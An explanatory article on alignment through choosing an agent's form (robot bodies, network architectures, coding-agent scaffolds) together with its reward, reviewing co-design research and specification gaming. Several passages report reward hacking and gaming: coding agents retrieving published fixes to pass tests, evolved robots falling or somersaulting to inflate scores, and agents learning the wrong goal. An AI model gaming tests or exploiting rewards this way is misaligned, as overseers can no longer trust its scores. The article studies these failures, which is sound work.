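# Choosing an agent's form together with its goal as a way to align it

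## What it means to choose an agent's form as well as its goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and picks actions. Its designer chooses both its form and its reward. The form is everything about the agent that the designer settles before it learns or acts: its body and sensors, the actions open to it, the architecture of its neural network (how many units it has and how they connect), and any tools or control software around it. The reward is a number that the training process uses to measure how well the agent is doing. Discussions of alignment, the problem of getting an agent to pursue the goal its designer intended, tend to start from the reward. Treating the form as open too means asking whether some bodies, networks or sets of tools lead to the intended behaviour more reliably than others.

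*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) divides an agent into an architecture and a program that runs on it. The measure of success is separate from both and defines the designer's problem. The architecture limits which behaviours are possible. For example, a chess program that needs a very long search to find the best move is no use on a personal computer in a timed tournament. The paper looks for the best program for a fixed machine. *Co-Design Gym* (Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) varies the machine as well as the program. In its terms, an agent's embodiment determines what it can do, and its policy determines what it does. "Embodiment" here includes the abilities of a game character and the interfaces of a software agent, as well as physical bodies.

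### A robot and a coding agent

*BodyGen* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates simulated robots that show the division clearly. It represents a robot's morphology, or physical form, as a graph. Each node is a limb with a length, size and material, and each edge is a joint with a range of rotation and a maximum motor torque. A design stage adds or deletes limbs and then sets these attributes. After that, the body stays fixed and the robot learns a policy for moving it. A policy, which roboticists call a controller, is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it observes. The robot's policy takes the forces, positions and velocities at the limbs as input and sets the torque at each joint. The robot receives a reward at every time step, and the sum over an episode is its fitness.

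A coding agent is built around a large language model. On its own, the model takes text in and puts text out, keeps no memory between calls, and cannot execute anything, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Other software has to call it in a loop, carry out the commands it writes, and feed back the results. Developers call this surrounding layer of prompts, tools, memory and control code a scaffold or a harness. Some use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop, but in the broad use either word covers everything except the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts even the choice of model as part of the harness.

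Scaffolds differ considerably. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, counted 18 tools in Anthropic's Claude Code and 21 in OpenAI's Codex, and built a bare alternative with no standing instructions and one working tool, a command line. In training, the reward is often the pass or fail result of a test suite. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team builds such tests from real software projects. A valid test must fail on the code before a known repair and pass on the code after it.

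| | Walking robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Limbs, joints, motor limits, sensors, architecture of the control network | Architecture of the language model, prompts, tools, memory, control code |
| Learned | Weights of the control network | Weights of the language model |
| Rewarded | For example, distance covered | For example, tests passed |

A coding agent's policy depends on its scaffold as well as its weights, so the same model can behave very differently with other prompts or tools. A developer can therefore change the form of a finished coding agent, and with it the behaviour, without retraining the model, whereas a walking robot usually has to learn again after it gets a new leg.

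### How a reward and a goal come apart

A reward is a single number, such as one point for each metre the robot moves forward, and not every goal can be expressed that way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a step-by-step reward can express a goal exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five consistency conditions. Some sensible-looking goals violate these conditions, such as doing as well as possible on one measure while keeping the average on another above a limit. The result also covers the usual case in engineering, where the preferences belong to a designer and the agent receives only a signal.

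Most mismatches arise more simply, when the designer writes down something easier to measure than the intended goal. The intended goal is what the designer wants, even if nobody has stated it correctly. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which is an imperfect stand-in for that goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The researchers also measured total commute time, which they did not use when training on the proxy. This was the true reward, the separate measure that represents the intended goal in an experiment. When they trained the cars on average speed alone, higher speeds no longer went with shorter commutes, and commute times were worse than under the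 human-like driving policy the cars had started from.

That is a case of reward hacking, because the agent scores well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a simpler example, in which an agent in a racing game spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. It is less obvious exactly what should count as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues say it has occurred if training on a plausible proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. An earlier definition calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. Nearly every proxy is hackable by that definition, and as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this does not establish whether the trained policy is any good.

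An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and then pursue that goal competently in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralization. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studied agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. An agent in a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles perfectly well, which distinguishes this failure from a general loss of skill in unfamiliar surroundings. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer may also specify the goal badly, and the agent may then generalize badly from that specification.

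### The problem in symbols

Write $m$ for a form and $r$ for a reward. Training turns the pair into a policy, $\pi_{m,r}$. Let $G(m,\pi)$ stand for how well an agent with form $m$ and policy $\pi$ does on the intended goal. A designer who can choose both form and reward faces the problem

$$(m^*, r^*) = \arg\max_{m,\,r}\; G(m,\, \pi_{m,r}).$$

The problem has two levels. An inner loop trains a policy for one form, using only the reward $r$. An outer loop compares the trained agents and changes the form, the reward or both. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) formulates robot design in nearly this way, with a measured fitness in place of $G$. If the form cannot change, the problem becomes choosing the best reward for a given agent, which is known as the optimal reward problem.

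Ordinary co-design, the search over an agent's form and policy together, looks similar but leaves out the intended goal. With $J_r(m,\pi)$ for the total reward that an agent expects to earn, it reads

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m}\; J_r(m,\, \pi_{m,r}), \qquad \pi_{m,r} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J_r(m,\, \pi).$$

The same reward $r$ trains each policy and determines which form is chosen. Lu and colleagues use this formula, as do Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that the automated search for neural network architectures follows the same formula, with the network's structure in place of the body and its weights in place of the controller. For software agents, *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a similar setup in which developers revise the scaffold to raise an expected task score but leave the model unchanged,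 so the outer loop has no training inside it.

Newatia and colleagues define the "design gap" for such searches as the best score that any form allows minus the best score that the current form allows. The gap is never negative, because a search over all forms includes the current one. But this guarantee covers only the stated reward, $J_r$, not the intended goal, $G$. Similarly, BodyGen's robots scored on average about 60% higher on the stated reward than those of the best earlier methods. Checking whether a form also brings behaviour closer to the intended goal requires a second measurement, which much of the work on robots lacks.

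A small gap in scores between agents of different forms is no more informative about the goal than a large one. Park and colleagues found that, with the newest language models, their one-tool scaffold solved about as many of 100 software tasks as Claude Code and Codex did, often at half the cost. The agents' form therefore made little difference to the stated score, but that score counts only tasks passed, and two agents can pass the same test by quite different means.

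Searching over both form and reward also takes a lot of training. Even a slight change to a body can make an existing controller useless, so each candidate typically needs training from scratch. With ten forms and ten rewards, a designer must train 100 pairs to try every combination, but only 19 to start from one pair and vary each part separately. Newatia and colleagues concede that when training resources are limited, training a single form better can beat a joint search.

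### Why one change at a time can fail

Choosing form and reward together is worth the extra effort only if the two interact. Suppose a designer wants a robot that leaves a living room clean and tidy, and scores the result out of 100. Form A is a vacuum cleaner on wheels, and form B is the same machine with an arm. Reward 1 measures the dust collected, and reward 2 measures how much of the floor is clean and how many objects are back in their places. The scores below are invented.

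| Mark on the intended goal | Reward 1: dust collected | Reward 2: clean and tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Form A: no arm | 60 | 50 |
| Form B: with arm | 40 | 90 |

The designer begins with form A and reward 1. The robot cleans the floor fairly well, and the room scores 60. Changing only the reward lowers the score to 50, because a robot without an arm can only push stray objects around, and it neglects the dust while doing so. Changing only the form lowers the score to 40, because the robot now earns more by tipping out the plant pots and vacuuming up the soil. Changing both raises the score to 90, a gain of 30 points, although the separate losses of 10 and 20 would suggest a loss of 30.

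A designer who tests single changes and keeps only improvements will stay at 60. Dividing the work does not help either, because a hardware team that has to use reward 1 will choose form A, and a training team that receives form A will choose reward 1. But a designer who starts from either of the two worse combinations can reach 90 with one change. If the effects of form and reward simply added up, the designer would not get stuck from any starting point, so experiments are needed to find out whether real agents resemble this one.

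So far the designer could see the marks on the intended goal. Now suppose the designer can see only the reward earned, and that under reward 1 form A earns 70 and form B, with its soil, earns 95. Ordinary co-design picks form B, which raises the visible score by 25 points but lowers the mark on the intended goal from 60 to 40. Every step of the search over forms has worked as specified, and the result is the robot best equipped to exploit the fault in the reward.

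Adding rewards to the search makes this worse unless something else judges the outcome. Scores under two different rewards have no common scale, and a reward that gave full marks for any behaviour would outscore both. The outer loop therefore needs a score that does not change with $r$, and in practice that score is another proxy. Fang and colleagues had a language model propose both bodies and rewards, and judged each robot by its performance (distance travelled, or height in a jumping task) divided by the volume of its body. For a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, this figure rose from about 12,000 with the standard human design to about 495,000, while the distance fell from 254 to 136, so the new design is better only if the aim was to save material rather than to go far.

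### Three ways in which form might help

A form might make the intended behaviour easier to learn. Wang and colleagues cite the passive dynamic walker, a mechanism whose shape alone gives it a stable gait without software control. They add that such bodies manage only a narrow range of behaviours in suitable surroundings. A more basic limit is that a form can make a behaviour easier to learn whether or not that behaviour serves the intended goal. The arm that helps with tidying also helps with the plant pots. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a better internal model of the world helps an agent that plans ahead make fewer mistakes, but if the agent's internal measure of success is wrong, the better model lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

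Another option is to remove the agent's means of exploiting a faulty reward. A vacuum cleaner without an arm leaves the pots alone, which makes it the better choice under reward 1. Here the form limits capability, meaning what an agent can bring about given its form and training, and there are theorems on when such limits make a faulty reward safer. The Qwen Team tried a similar approach with coding agents, which can pass a test by finding the published repair instead of working one out. The team changed the agents' form by cutting network access for tasks that did not need it, and changed their surroundings by deleting later entries from the projects' histories. Even so, in about 4% of one model's training runs the agent retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. Hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on the team's measure only after the developers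 also filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what the agents did. Restrictions can also rule out good outcomes, as in the living room, where removing the arm rules out the 90 as well as the 40.

Finally, form might change which of several goals an agent learns when all of them fit its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting spheres in the right order, alongside an expert partner that already knew the order. Visiting the spheres in that order and following the partner earned the same reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing points and could observe the losses. An agent that couldn't see its partner could not have learned to follow it. But it would also have lost its easiest way to discover the right order, so restricting its form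 might have left it with no useful goal. A network's architecture may instead make one rule easier to learn than another without ruling out either.

The cases test these possibilities one by one. For the most part, the cases on robot bodies concern how easily an agent learns, the comparisons of network architectures concern which goal it learns, and the experiments that grant or withhold capabilities concern the means it has to exploit a reward.

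## Evolved robot bodies: faster learning, and a search that gets stuck

Evolutionary robotics designs robots by selection and small random changes. Most work in the field has kept either the bodies or the controllers simple, because every new body needs a controller before anyone can score it. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, eased this limit with a system called Deep Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (DERL). An outer loop evolves the bodies, and an inner loop uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train a neural network to control each one.

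### How DERL evolves a body

DERL's bodies come from a design space called UNIMAL, short for "universal animal". Each body is a tree of rigid parts joined by motorised hinges, with a sphere for the head at the root and cylinders for the limbs. A mutation can add or delete limbs, change their size or density, or change a joint's directions of rotation, angle limits or gear ratio. Bodies stay symmetrical from left to right, which makes sideways balance easier to learn. Even with this restriction, there are about $10^{18}$ possible bodies with fewer than ten limbs.

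A run starts with 576 random bodies. Each trains for 5 million steps in a physics simulator, and its fitness is its average reward near the end of training. The program then picks four bodies at random, makes a mutated copy of the fittest, trains the copy, and removes the oldest body in the population. The copy's controller starts from random weights, so it inherits none of its parent's skill. With 288 of these tournaments running at once, a typical run trained 4,000 bodies over about ten generations in less than 16 hours.

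Gupta and colleagues ran the evolution separately in three environments. On flat terrain, the robot only has to move forward as far as it can. On variable terrain, it has to cross hills, steps and rubble that change in every episode. In the hardest environment, it also has to push a box over such terrain to a given spot. For the two environments without a box, the reward at each time step is

$$r_t = v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

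where $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed and $a$ stands for the commands to its motors. The second term is a very weak penalty on effort, and the tournaments ignore it. In the box task, the robot earns reward for getting closer to the box and for moving the box closer to its destination. Researchers often tailor such rewards to a particular body, which is impractical when the body keeps changing. Gupta and colleagues kept the reward simple and relied on the evolution of bodies to make the task learnable.

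The average fitness of the population roughly tripled on flat and variable terrain and doubled in the box task. The bodies also came to suit their surroundings. Some flat-terrain robots moved by falling forward and catching themselves on a single limb attached to the head. Robots from variable terrain often had a pair of limbs there, which made them steadier. Those from the box task grew pincer-like arms that reached forward.

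### Learning new tasks

Gupta and colleagues trained the ten best bodies from each environment on eight new tasks to find out whether a body helps with more than the task it evolved for. Four tasks tested agility: running back and forth, reaching given points, getting past obstacles, and exploring. Two tested stability, on a slope and in a bowl-shaped valley, and two tested manipulation, with a box on a slope and with a ball. Every controller started from scratch, with five random seeds per body, so that differences in reward came from the bodies alone.

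Bodies from the box environment beat bodies from flat terrain on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from variable terrain beat the flat-terrain bodies on five of the six agility and stability tasks and did about equally well on manipulation, which their evolution had not prepared them for. When the researchers cut practice from 5 million steps to 1 million, the differences grew across all the tasks. Some of this is unsurprising, since pushing a box up a slope is close to what the bodies from the box environment had evolved to do. But those bodies also beat the flat-terrain bodies on at least three of the four agility tasks, all of which take place on flat ground.

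### Learning faster from one generation to the next

More than a century ago, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that skills which early generations have to learn can gradually become innate in later ones, even though parents do not pass on what they learned. If learning takes time and energy, quick learners have an advantage, so over many generations natural selection favours whatever makes them quick. Gupta and colleagues report a version of this in which the inherited advantage lies in the body, which they call a morphological Baldwin effect.

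The researchers measured how much practice each ancestor of the 100 best robots in the final populations needed to reach a fixed score, the 75th percentile of the initial population. Within ten generations, the average learning time fell by half. In one lineage on flat terrain, the eighth-generation robot matched the first-generation robot's final score in a fifth of the time and eventually doubled that score. Tournaments compared only performance at the end of practice, so DERL never selected directly for learning speed.

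Gupta and colleagues think that the search favoured bodies that are easier to control. Later generations used less energy for the reward they earned, relative to their mass, and more of them could stand up without any control. The robots that used less energy also tended to learn faster and reach higher final scores. If one property of the body improves both, selecting for the final score also selects for faster learning. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. A rival explanation is that 5 million steps gave slow learners too little time to reach their best scores. Later experiments with soft robots, described below, lend this some support.

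### Where the sensors sit

A body also determines what an agent can observe. In *A good body is all you need*, Powers, Grindle and colleagues (2021) studied how the position of a robot's sensors affects catastrophic interference, which occurs when training improves performance in one environment but reduces it by more in others. Their robot is a square with two wheels and two light sensors, and its entire controller is two weights that connect the sensors to the wheels. It has to reach a light from four starting positions, which serve as the environments. The robot was simple enough for the researchers to test a grid of 6,561 sensor placements with 14,641 controllers each, about 96 million combinations.

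With a conventional symmetrical placement, 0.18% of the controllers reached the light from all four positions, compared with 12.06% with the best placement, which was asymmetrical. Interference also fell. On a very similar asymmetrical robot, 65% of the controllers that worked from at least one position worked from all four, compared with 1.4% on the symmetrical robot.

These shares matter for training, because all four search methods that Powers and colleagues tried found a good controller in fewer attempts when the sensor placement had many of them. Searching over sensor placements and weights together also worked better than searching over just the weights of the symmetrical robot. The weights-only search had two numbers to find instead of six, but it never found a controller that succeeded from all four positions in the attempts available.

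As the joint search went on, the robots' sensor readings became more alike across the four environments, so one simple rule could work in all of them. A body like this helps only if the right action is the same in every environment. If the designer wanted the robot to avoid the light in one environment, sensors that made the environments look alike would hide the difference.

### Sharing controllers to test more bodies

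DERL needs so much computation mainly because it trains every body separately. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) presents LOKI, which searches the same UNIMAL space but trains one controller for many similar bodies. LOKI first sorts half a million random bodies into 40 clusters. In each cluster, it trains a shared controller on a pool of 20 bodies. After every second round of training, it draws 128 random bodies from the cluster, tests them with the current controller, and replaces the two weakest bodies in the pool with the best two from the draw. Bodies compete only within their own cluster, so one successful type cannot take over the whole population.

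| | DERL | LOKI |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies tested | 4,000 | 3.12 million |
| Simulation steps | 20 billion | 4.62 billion |
| Training computation per body | 160 billion operations | 100 billion operations |
| Best score on flat terrain | 5,761 | 5,672 |
| Clusters represented in the final 100 bodies | 15 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

LOKI's 3.12 million tests covered roughly 390,000 different bodies, because each body came up about eight times on average. That is still almost 100 times as many bodies as DERL tried. LOKI uses less computation only per body tested. Its controllers are much larger networks, and multiplying the figures out gives roughly 500 times as much training computation in total as DERL used.

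LOKI's bodies evolved only on flat terrain, where their best score was below DERL's by less than the margin of error. But when trained from scratch on eight new tasks, they beat DERL's flat-terrain bodies on six. Their average reward for crossing a field of low bumps was 1,908, compared with 981 for DERL's bodies, and for pushing a box uphill it was 3,148, compared with 1,519. DERL's bodies did better on a slope and on a course with relatively few obstacles, the tasks most like running on flat ground. A varied population therefore seems to give some of the benefit that Gupta and colleagues obtained from harder environments.

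Sharing a controller can also distort the comparison between bodies. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), which describes another co-design system, acknowledges that a shared controller of limited capacity may learn some bodies more readily than others. A body's score then depends partly on how well the controller has learned to use it, and the search shifts towards bodies the controller already handles well.

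### Why good bodies get discarded

Many systems avoid training each body from scratch by evolving the body and controller together, so a changed body starts with its parent's controller. That controller may not suit the new body, as *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a thought experiment. A four-legged robot has learned to swing each leg forward with just enough force to take a step. A mutation then gives it longer legs, which could take longer strides, but the old controller swings them with too little force. The robot walks badly, and the search discards the design.

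In the earlier notation, with $\pi_{m,r}$ for the trained controller and $J_r$ for the expected reward, a fair test of a new body $m'$ against the old body $m$ would compare

$$J_r(m,\,\pi_{m,r}) \quad\text{with}\quad J_r(m',\,\pi_{m',r}).$$

The search uses $J_r(m',\,\pi_{m,r})$, the reward that the new body earns with the old body's controller, in place of the second quantity. The longer the old body and its controller have adapted to each other, the more this understates the new body's worth. Eventually almost any change to the body lowers the score, and the search settles on a mediocre design, a problem researchers call premature convergence.

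Sometimes the old controller does not fit the new body. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a mutation can change the layout of sensors and motors, and a network with fixed inputs and outputs then needs substantial retraining. *Identifying and Exploiting Structure in Robot Co-Design* (2026) analysed two locomotion and two manipulation tasks and found that, among the better designs, quality varies along directions that combine body and control. A search that changes one part at a time can get stuck among these designs for the same reason as the designer of the cleaning robot in the previous section. Here the interaction is between body and controller, and the reward stays fixed.

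### Giving new bodies time to adapt

Cheney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by temporarily protecting new bodies from competition with older ones. They simulated soft robots made of small cubes, or voxels, some of which expand and contract rhythmically like muscle while others deform passively. Each mutation changed either the body or the controller. They recorded how many generations had passed since each robot's body last changed. One robot could eliminate another only if it travelled farther and its body had changed at least as recently.

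In 30 runs of 5,000 generations, the best robots travelled 32.0 voxels on average with protection and 21.7 without. Unprotected runs made almost no progress after the first 1,000 generations. The researchers also counted "overtakes", in which a new body started out worse than its parent and later surpassed it. Runs averaged 76.7 overtakes with protection and 1.4 without, so an ordinary search was discarding many bodies that needed only a better-fitted controller.

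Protection also keeps the population more varied, and that variety alone might have produced the gain. To check this, Cheney and colleagues protected new controllers instead and gave the bodies time to adapt to them. These robots travelled 22.0 voxels, not significantly farther than the unprotected ones. The benefit therefore came from giving controllers time to adapt to new bodies.

The method needed adjusting for a harder problem, in which neural networks controlled the robots in response to sensors. Without the adjustment, protection raised the distance only from 13.9 to 17.2 voxels. When the researchers counted a body as new only after a large change, the distance rose to 31.3.

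### Searching for bodies alone

If adapting controllers causes the search to get stuck, a search that leaves the controller alone might find better bodies. Mertan and Cheney (2024) tested this in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, using two-dimensional soft robots. They ran four settings, with bodies of up to 25 or 49 voxels on either flat ground or an uneven, moving bridge. In one group of runs, a small neural network with sensors evolved together with the body. In the other, every muscle expanded and contracted in a fixed rhythm, and only the body evolved. The robots with the fixed rhythm scored higher in all four settings.

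To check whether that result only showed that a fixed rhythm is a good way to walk, the researchers trained neural networks to control the bodies that had evolved with it. In three of the four settings, these robots beat the ones from the joint search. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because retraining networks for the bodies from the joint search brought no improvement. The joint search had missed bodies that would have worked better with its own kind of controller.

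Mertan and Cheney describe this as a first-mover advantage. Controllers for early bodies have many generations to improve, while a later body has to compete before its controller has had the same chance. A fixed controller removes this advantage because each body then has only one possible score, but it also limits the robots to tasks simple enough to do without sensing anything.

Mertan and Cheney (2025) measured how often such searches fail to find a near-optimal robot in a larger study, *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*. They restricted the robots to a grid of three by three voxels and trained a controller for all 1,305,840 usable bodies. They then ran three evolutionary methods 100 times each. A result counted as near-optimal if it scored in the top 30% of the range of scores, which 308 bodies could do. The three methods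 succeeded in only 17, 22 and 13 of their 100 runs.

Protecting new bodies gave the lowest figure, although it also found the best single robot. Mertan and Cheney treated every change of one voxel as a new body, which may explain why protection helped less than in the original study. Depending on the method, 38 to 78 of the 100 runs ended on a body that changing one voxel would have improved, given a suitable controller. When the researchers supplied the bodies' estimated best scores directly, a search over bodies alone consistently found near-optimal designs with less computation. Moving from one body to a better one was therefore fairly easy once the search had those scores.

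Joint search did have one advantage, which is that it produced the best controllers for all five of the best bodies. For two of those bodies, training a controller on the finished body alone was very unlikely to do as well. During the joint search, the controller's ancestors had worked in a series of other bodies, and Mertan and Cheney think this kept the controller from getting stuck in a poor way of moving. A system like DERL, which trains every controller from scratch, avoids the mismatch between old controllers and new bodies, but it may underrate some bodies because controllers trained in only one body can get stuck.

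### Fast learners and good learners

A system that trains every controller from scratch still has to decide when to stop. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, argue that stopping too early produces the morphological Baldwin effect. They describe each robot's learning curve by the formula

$$f(C) = A \tanh\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{C}{C^*}\right),$$

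where $C$ is the amount of training so far and $C^*$ is the amount needed for training to run its course. $A$ is the highest score the body can reach, and $\alpha$ is the speed at which it approaches that score. In a carrying task, they estimated both numbers for 250 high-scoring soft robots and found a correlation of only 0.05 between them. A fast learner was no more likely than a slow one to turn out well, but it looks better if training ends early.

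Song and colleagues then evolved robots with different amounts of training, from 200 to 3,000 rounds each. With 200 rounds, the surviving robots learned faster over the generations, as they had in DERL, but with 3,000 rounds their learning speed stayed level. The researchers conclude that the effect is an artefact of short training and that evolution does not generally favour bodies that learn quickly.

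Whether this explains DERL's result depends on whether 5 million steps were enough. Gupta and colleagues wrote that most of their learning curves had levelled off by then, while Song and colleagues point to curves that were still rising. An experiment in *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* supports Song and colleagues' view. Among LOKI's bodies on flat terrain, most of the best performers after 5 million steps were no longer among the best after 15 million.

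DERL's measure of learning time also mixes learning speed with final ability, because it records when a robot reaches a fixed score. If two bodies have the same $\alpha$, but one can reach a score of 60 and the other 120, then by the formula above the second reaches 50 in a little over a third of the time. Some of the halving in learning time may therefore come from bodies that can reach higher final scores. Song and colleagues did not repeat the DERL experiment with longer training, which would be the most direct way to check this.

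Fully training every body takes a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues built AdaControl, a method that adjusts how much training each generation gets. It starts with 500 rounds and provisionally picks the survivors. If the survivors learn more than 10% faster on average than the whole population, fast learners are probably crowding out better bodies, and every robot trains for another 100 rounds before the next check. Training ends when the difference falls below 10%, or after 2,000 rounds. On three tasks, AdaControl found robots about as good as those from full training and used 65% to 81% less controller training. It also found a more varied set of good bodies than fixed schedules that used a similar amount of training.

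### When the body is good enough already

Changing the body would not always be worthwhile, even if a search could judge every body correctly. *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared co-design with training the controller alone on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Co-design could also change the lengths of the arm's two segments, and both methods had the same number of generations.

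For one target, co-design levelled off at a loss of about 0.02 within 20 to 30 generations, while training the controller alone took about 100 generations to level off at 0.03. Across many targets, co-design did best near obstacles and close to the limit of the arm's reach, where a different length could open a clear path. In the regions where it helped most, it beat training the controller alone for roughly 60% to 65% of targets. In open space, training the controller alone did as well or better.

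Zhang and colleagues describe three ways co-design failed. The extra choices slowed the search. Some arms suited one target so closely that they did worse on others nearby. Longer arms were heavier to swing, so they overshot, and the controller could not fully correct for it. These are reasons to search over bodies only when the existing body limits the robot. An engineer may not know that in advance, but can look for signs of it, such as a target that no controller can reach.

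### What the scores measured

All these comparisons use a score the researchers set in advance, such as distance covered, a light reached or a box moved. None of the studies includes a separate true reward to check that score against. The eight new tasks in the DERL experiment do not provide one, because each came with its own reward. They show that some bodies make many tasks easier to learn, presumably including tasks with badly chosen rewards.

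A reward can leave out a lot, even about how a robot does its task. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, describes two soft robots whose rewards for walking differed by only 0.2%. When a simple wave of muscle contractions with no sensing replaced their trained controllers, one scored 5.93 and the other 2.12. Across 874 bodies, the ordinary reward explained 10% to 39% of the variation in this second score, depending on the task. The second score is also limited, because a slightly different kind of wave reversed the two robots' ranking. Zhang measured how much a robot depends on its controller, not whether it does what its designer intended.

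The DERL experiment contains a small example of a reward that did not capture everything the researchers wanted. If forward movement had been the only real requirement, almost all the robots would have dropped to the ground immediately and moved like snakes. Gupta and colleagues wanted a variety of gaits, so they ended an episode whenever a robot's head sank below half its original height. They could not have detected the problem from the reward alone, because a robot that slithers forward gets the same reward as one that walks at the same speed.

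Letting the body vary makes such surprises more likely. Powers and colleagues warn that a wider range of bodies allows more ways to move, including unexpected ways to satisfy the stated objective, and that physical robots designed this way could injure or kill people working near them.

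## Robot bodies that score well without doing the intended task

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that set the torque at its joints, and the two evolved together. Sims wanted creatures that walked or crawled, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that his first attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving a little longer.

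### How a fall earns a score

A standing tower stores energy, which a fall turns into speed. If its centre of mass drops by a height $h$, the energy $mgh$ can become at most the same amount of energy of motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so the centre of mass can reach a speed of up to

$$v = \sqrt{2gh}.$$

With $g$ at 9.8 metres per second squared, a 1-metre drop produces a speed of up to 4.4 metres per second, and a 4-metre drop produces up to 8.9.

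Sims scored average speed over ten seconds, so a taller body could score more by falling over. The centre of a thin tower of height $H$ is $H/2$ above the ground. If the tower tips over its foot and lies flat, its centre moves $H/2$ to the side, which gives an average speed of $H/20$ metres per second. A 1-metre tower therefore scores 0.05 and a 20-metre tower scores 1, without counting any distance gained by somersaulting. If the body were fixed at 1 metre tall, this flaw would hardly matter, because even a slow walk beats 0.05. When height can change, each extra block raises the score a little, whereas a partly developed walking gait may score nothing.

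Sims fixed the measure by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that towers would already have fallen and could no longer gain from their height. Lehman and colleagues do not mention the falling bodies returning, and Sims's creatures went on to evolve many other ways of moving. However, a tower that could balance until scoring began would still benefit from falling.

### The jumping experiment

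Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it also produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

To rule out towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. Some creatures then scored almost ten times as high as before. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, turning a somersault that swung the foot up into the air without a jump.

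This repair failed because the score measured the height of one block, chosen at the start. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given the somersault almost no credit, since the head was near the ground by the time the foot was high. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third version of the score. The scores suggested a great success, and Krcah found the problem only by watching the creatures move.

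### Why a changeable body adds loopholes

Let $M$ be the set of bodies that a search may use. In the earlier notation, $J_r$ is the expected reward and $G$ is success on the intended goal. A loophole is a body and policy that earn at least some high score $c$ but fall below an acceptable standard $k$ on the goal:

$$L(M) = \{(m,\pi) : m \in M,\; J_r(m,\pi) \ge c,\; G(m,\pi) < k\}.$$

If a set $M'$ contains all the bodies in $M$, then $L(M)$ is a subset of $L(M')$. As long as the scoring stays the same, allowing more bodies can add loopholes but cannot remove any. For the same reason, the design gap that Newatia and colleagues define is never negative. The argument also applies to software, such as a search over scaffolds that uses a safety test as its score.

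The set of good solutions grows in the same way, so we can't tell from the argument which kind a search will find. That depends on which is easier to reach. In Sims's and Krcah's experiments, a longer body was easier to reach than a working gait or jump, and Lehman and colleagues think loopholes are often the simpler option.

A fixed body does not prevent exploits. The same collection includes several by agents that could change only how they moved:

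- A six-legged robot had to find the fastest gait for every combination of foot contact, including one in which no foot touched the ground. The researchers thought that case was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.
- Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box around. The arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and then carried it.
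- Characters in the video game NERO learned a wiggle that took them straight up walls, because of a bug in the game engine.

Each of these exploits required an unusual and fairly precise movement. Sims's towers needed hardly any control, because their shape produced the movement. Limiting what the policy can learn would therefore do little to prevent such towers.

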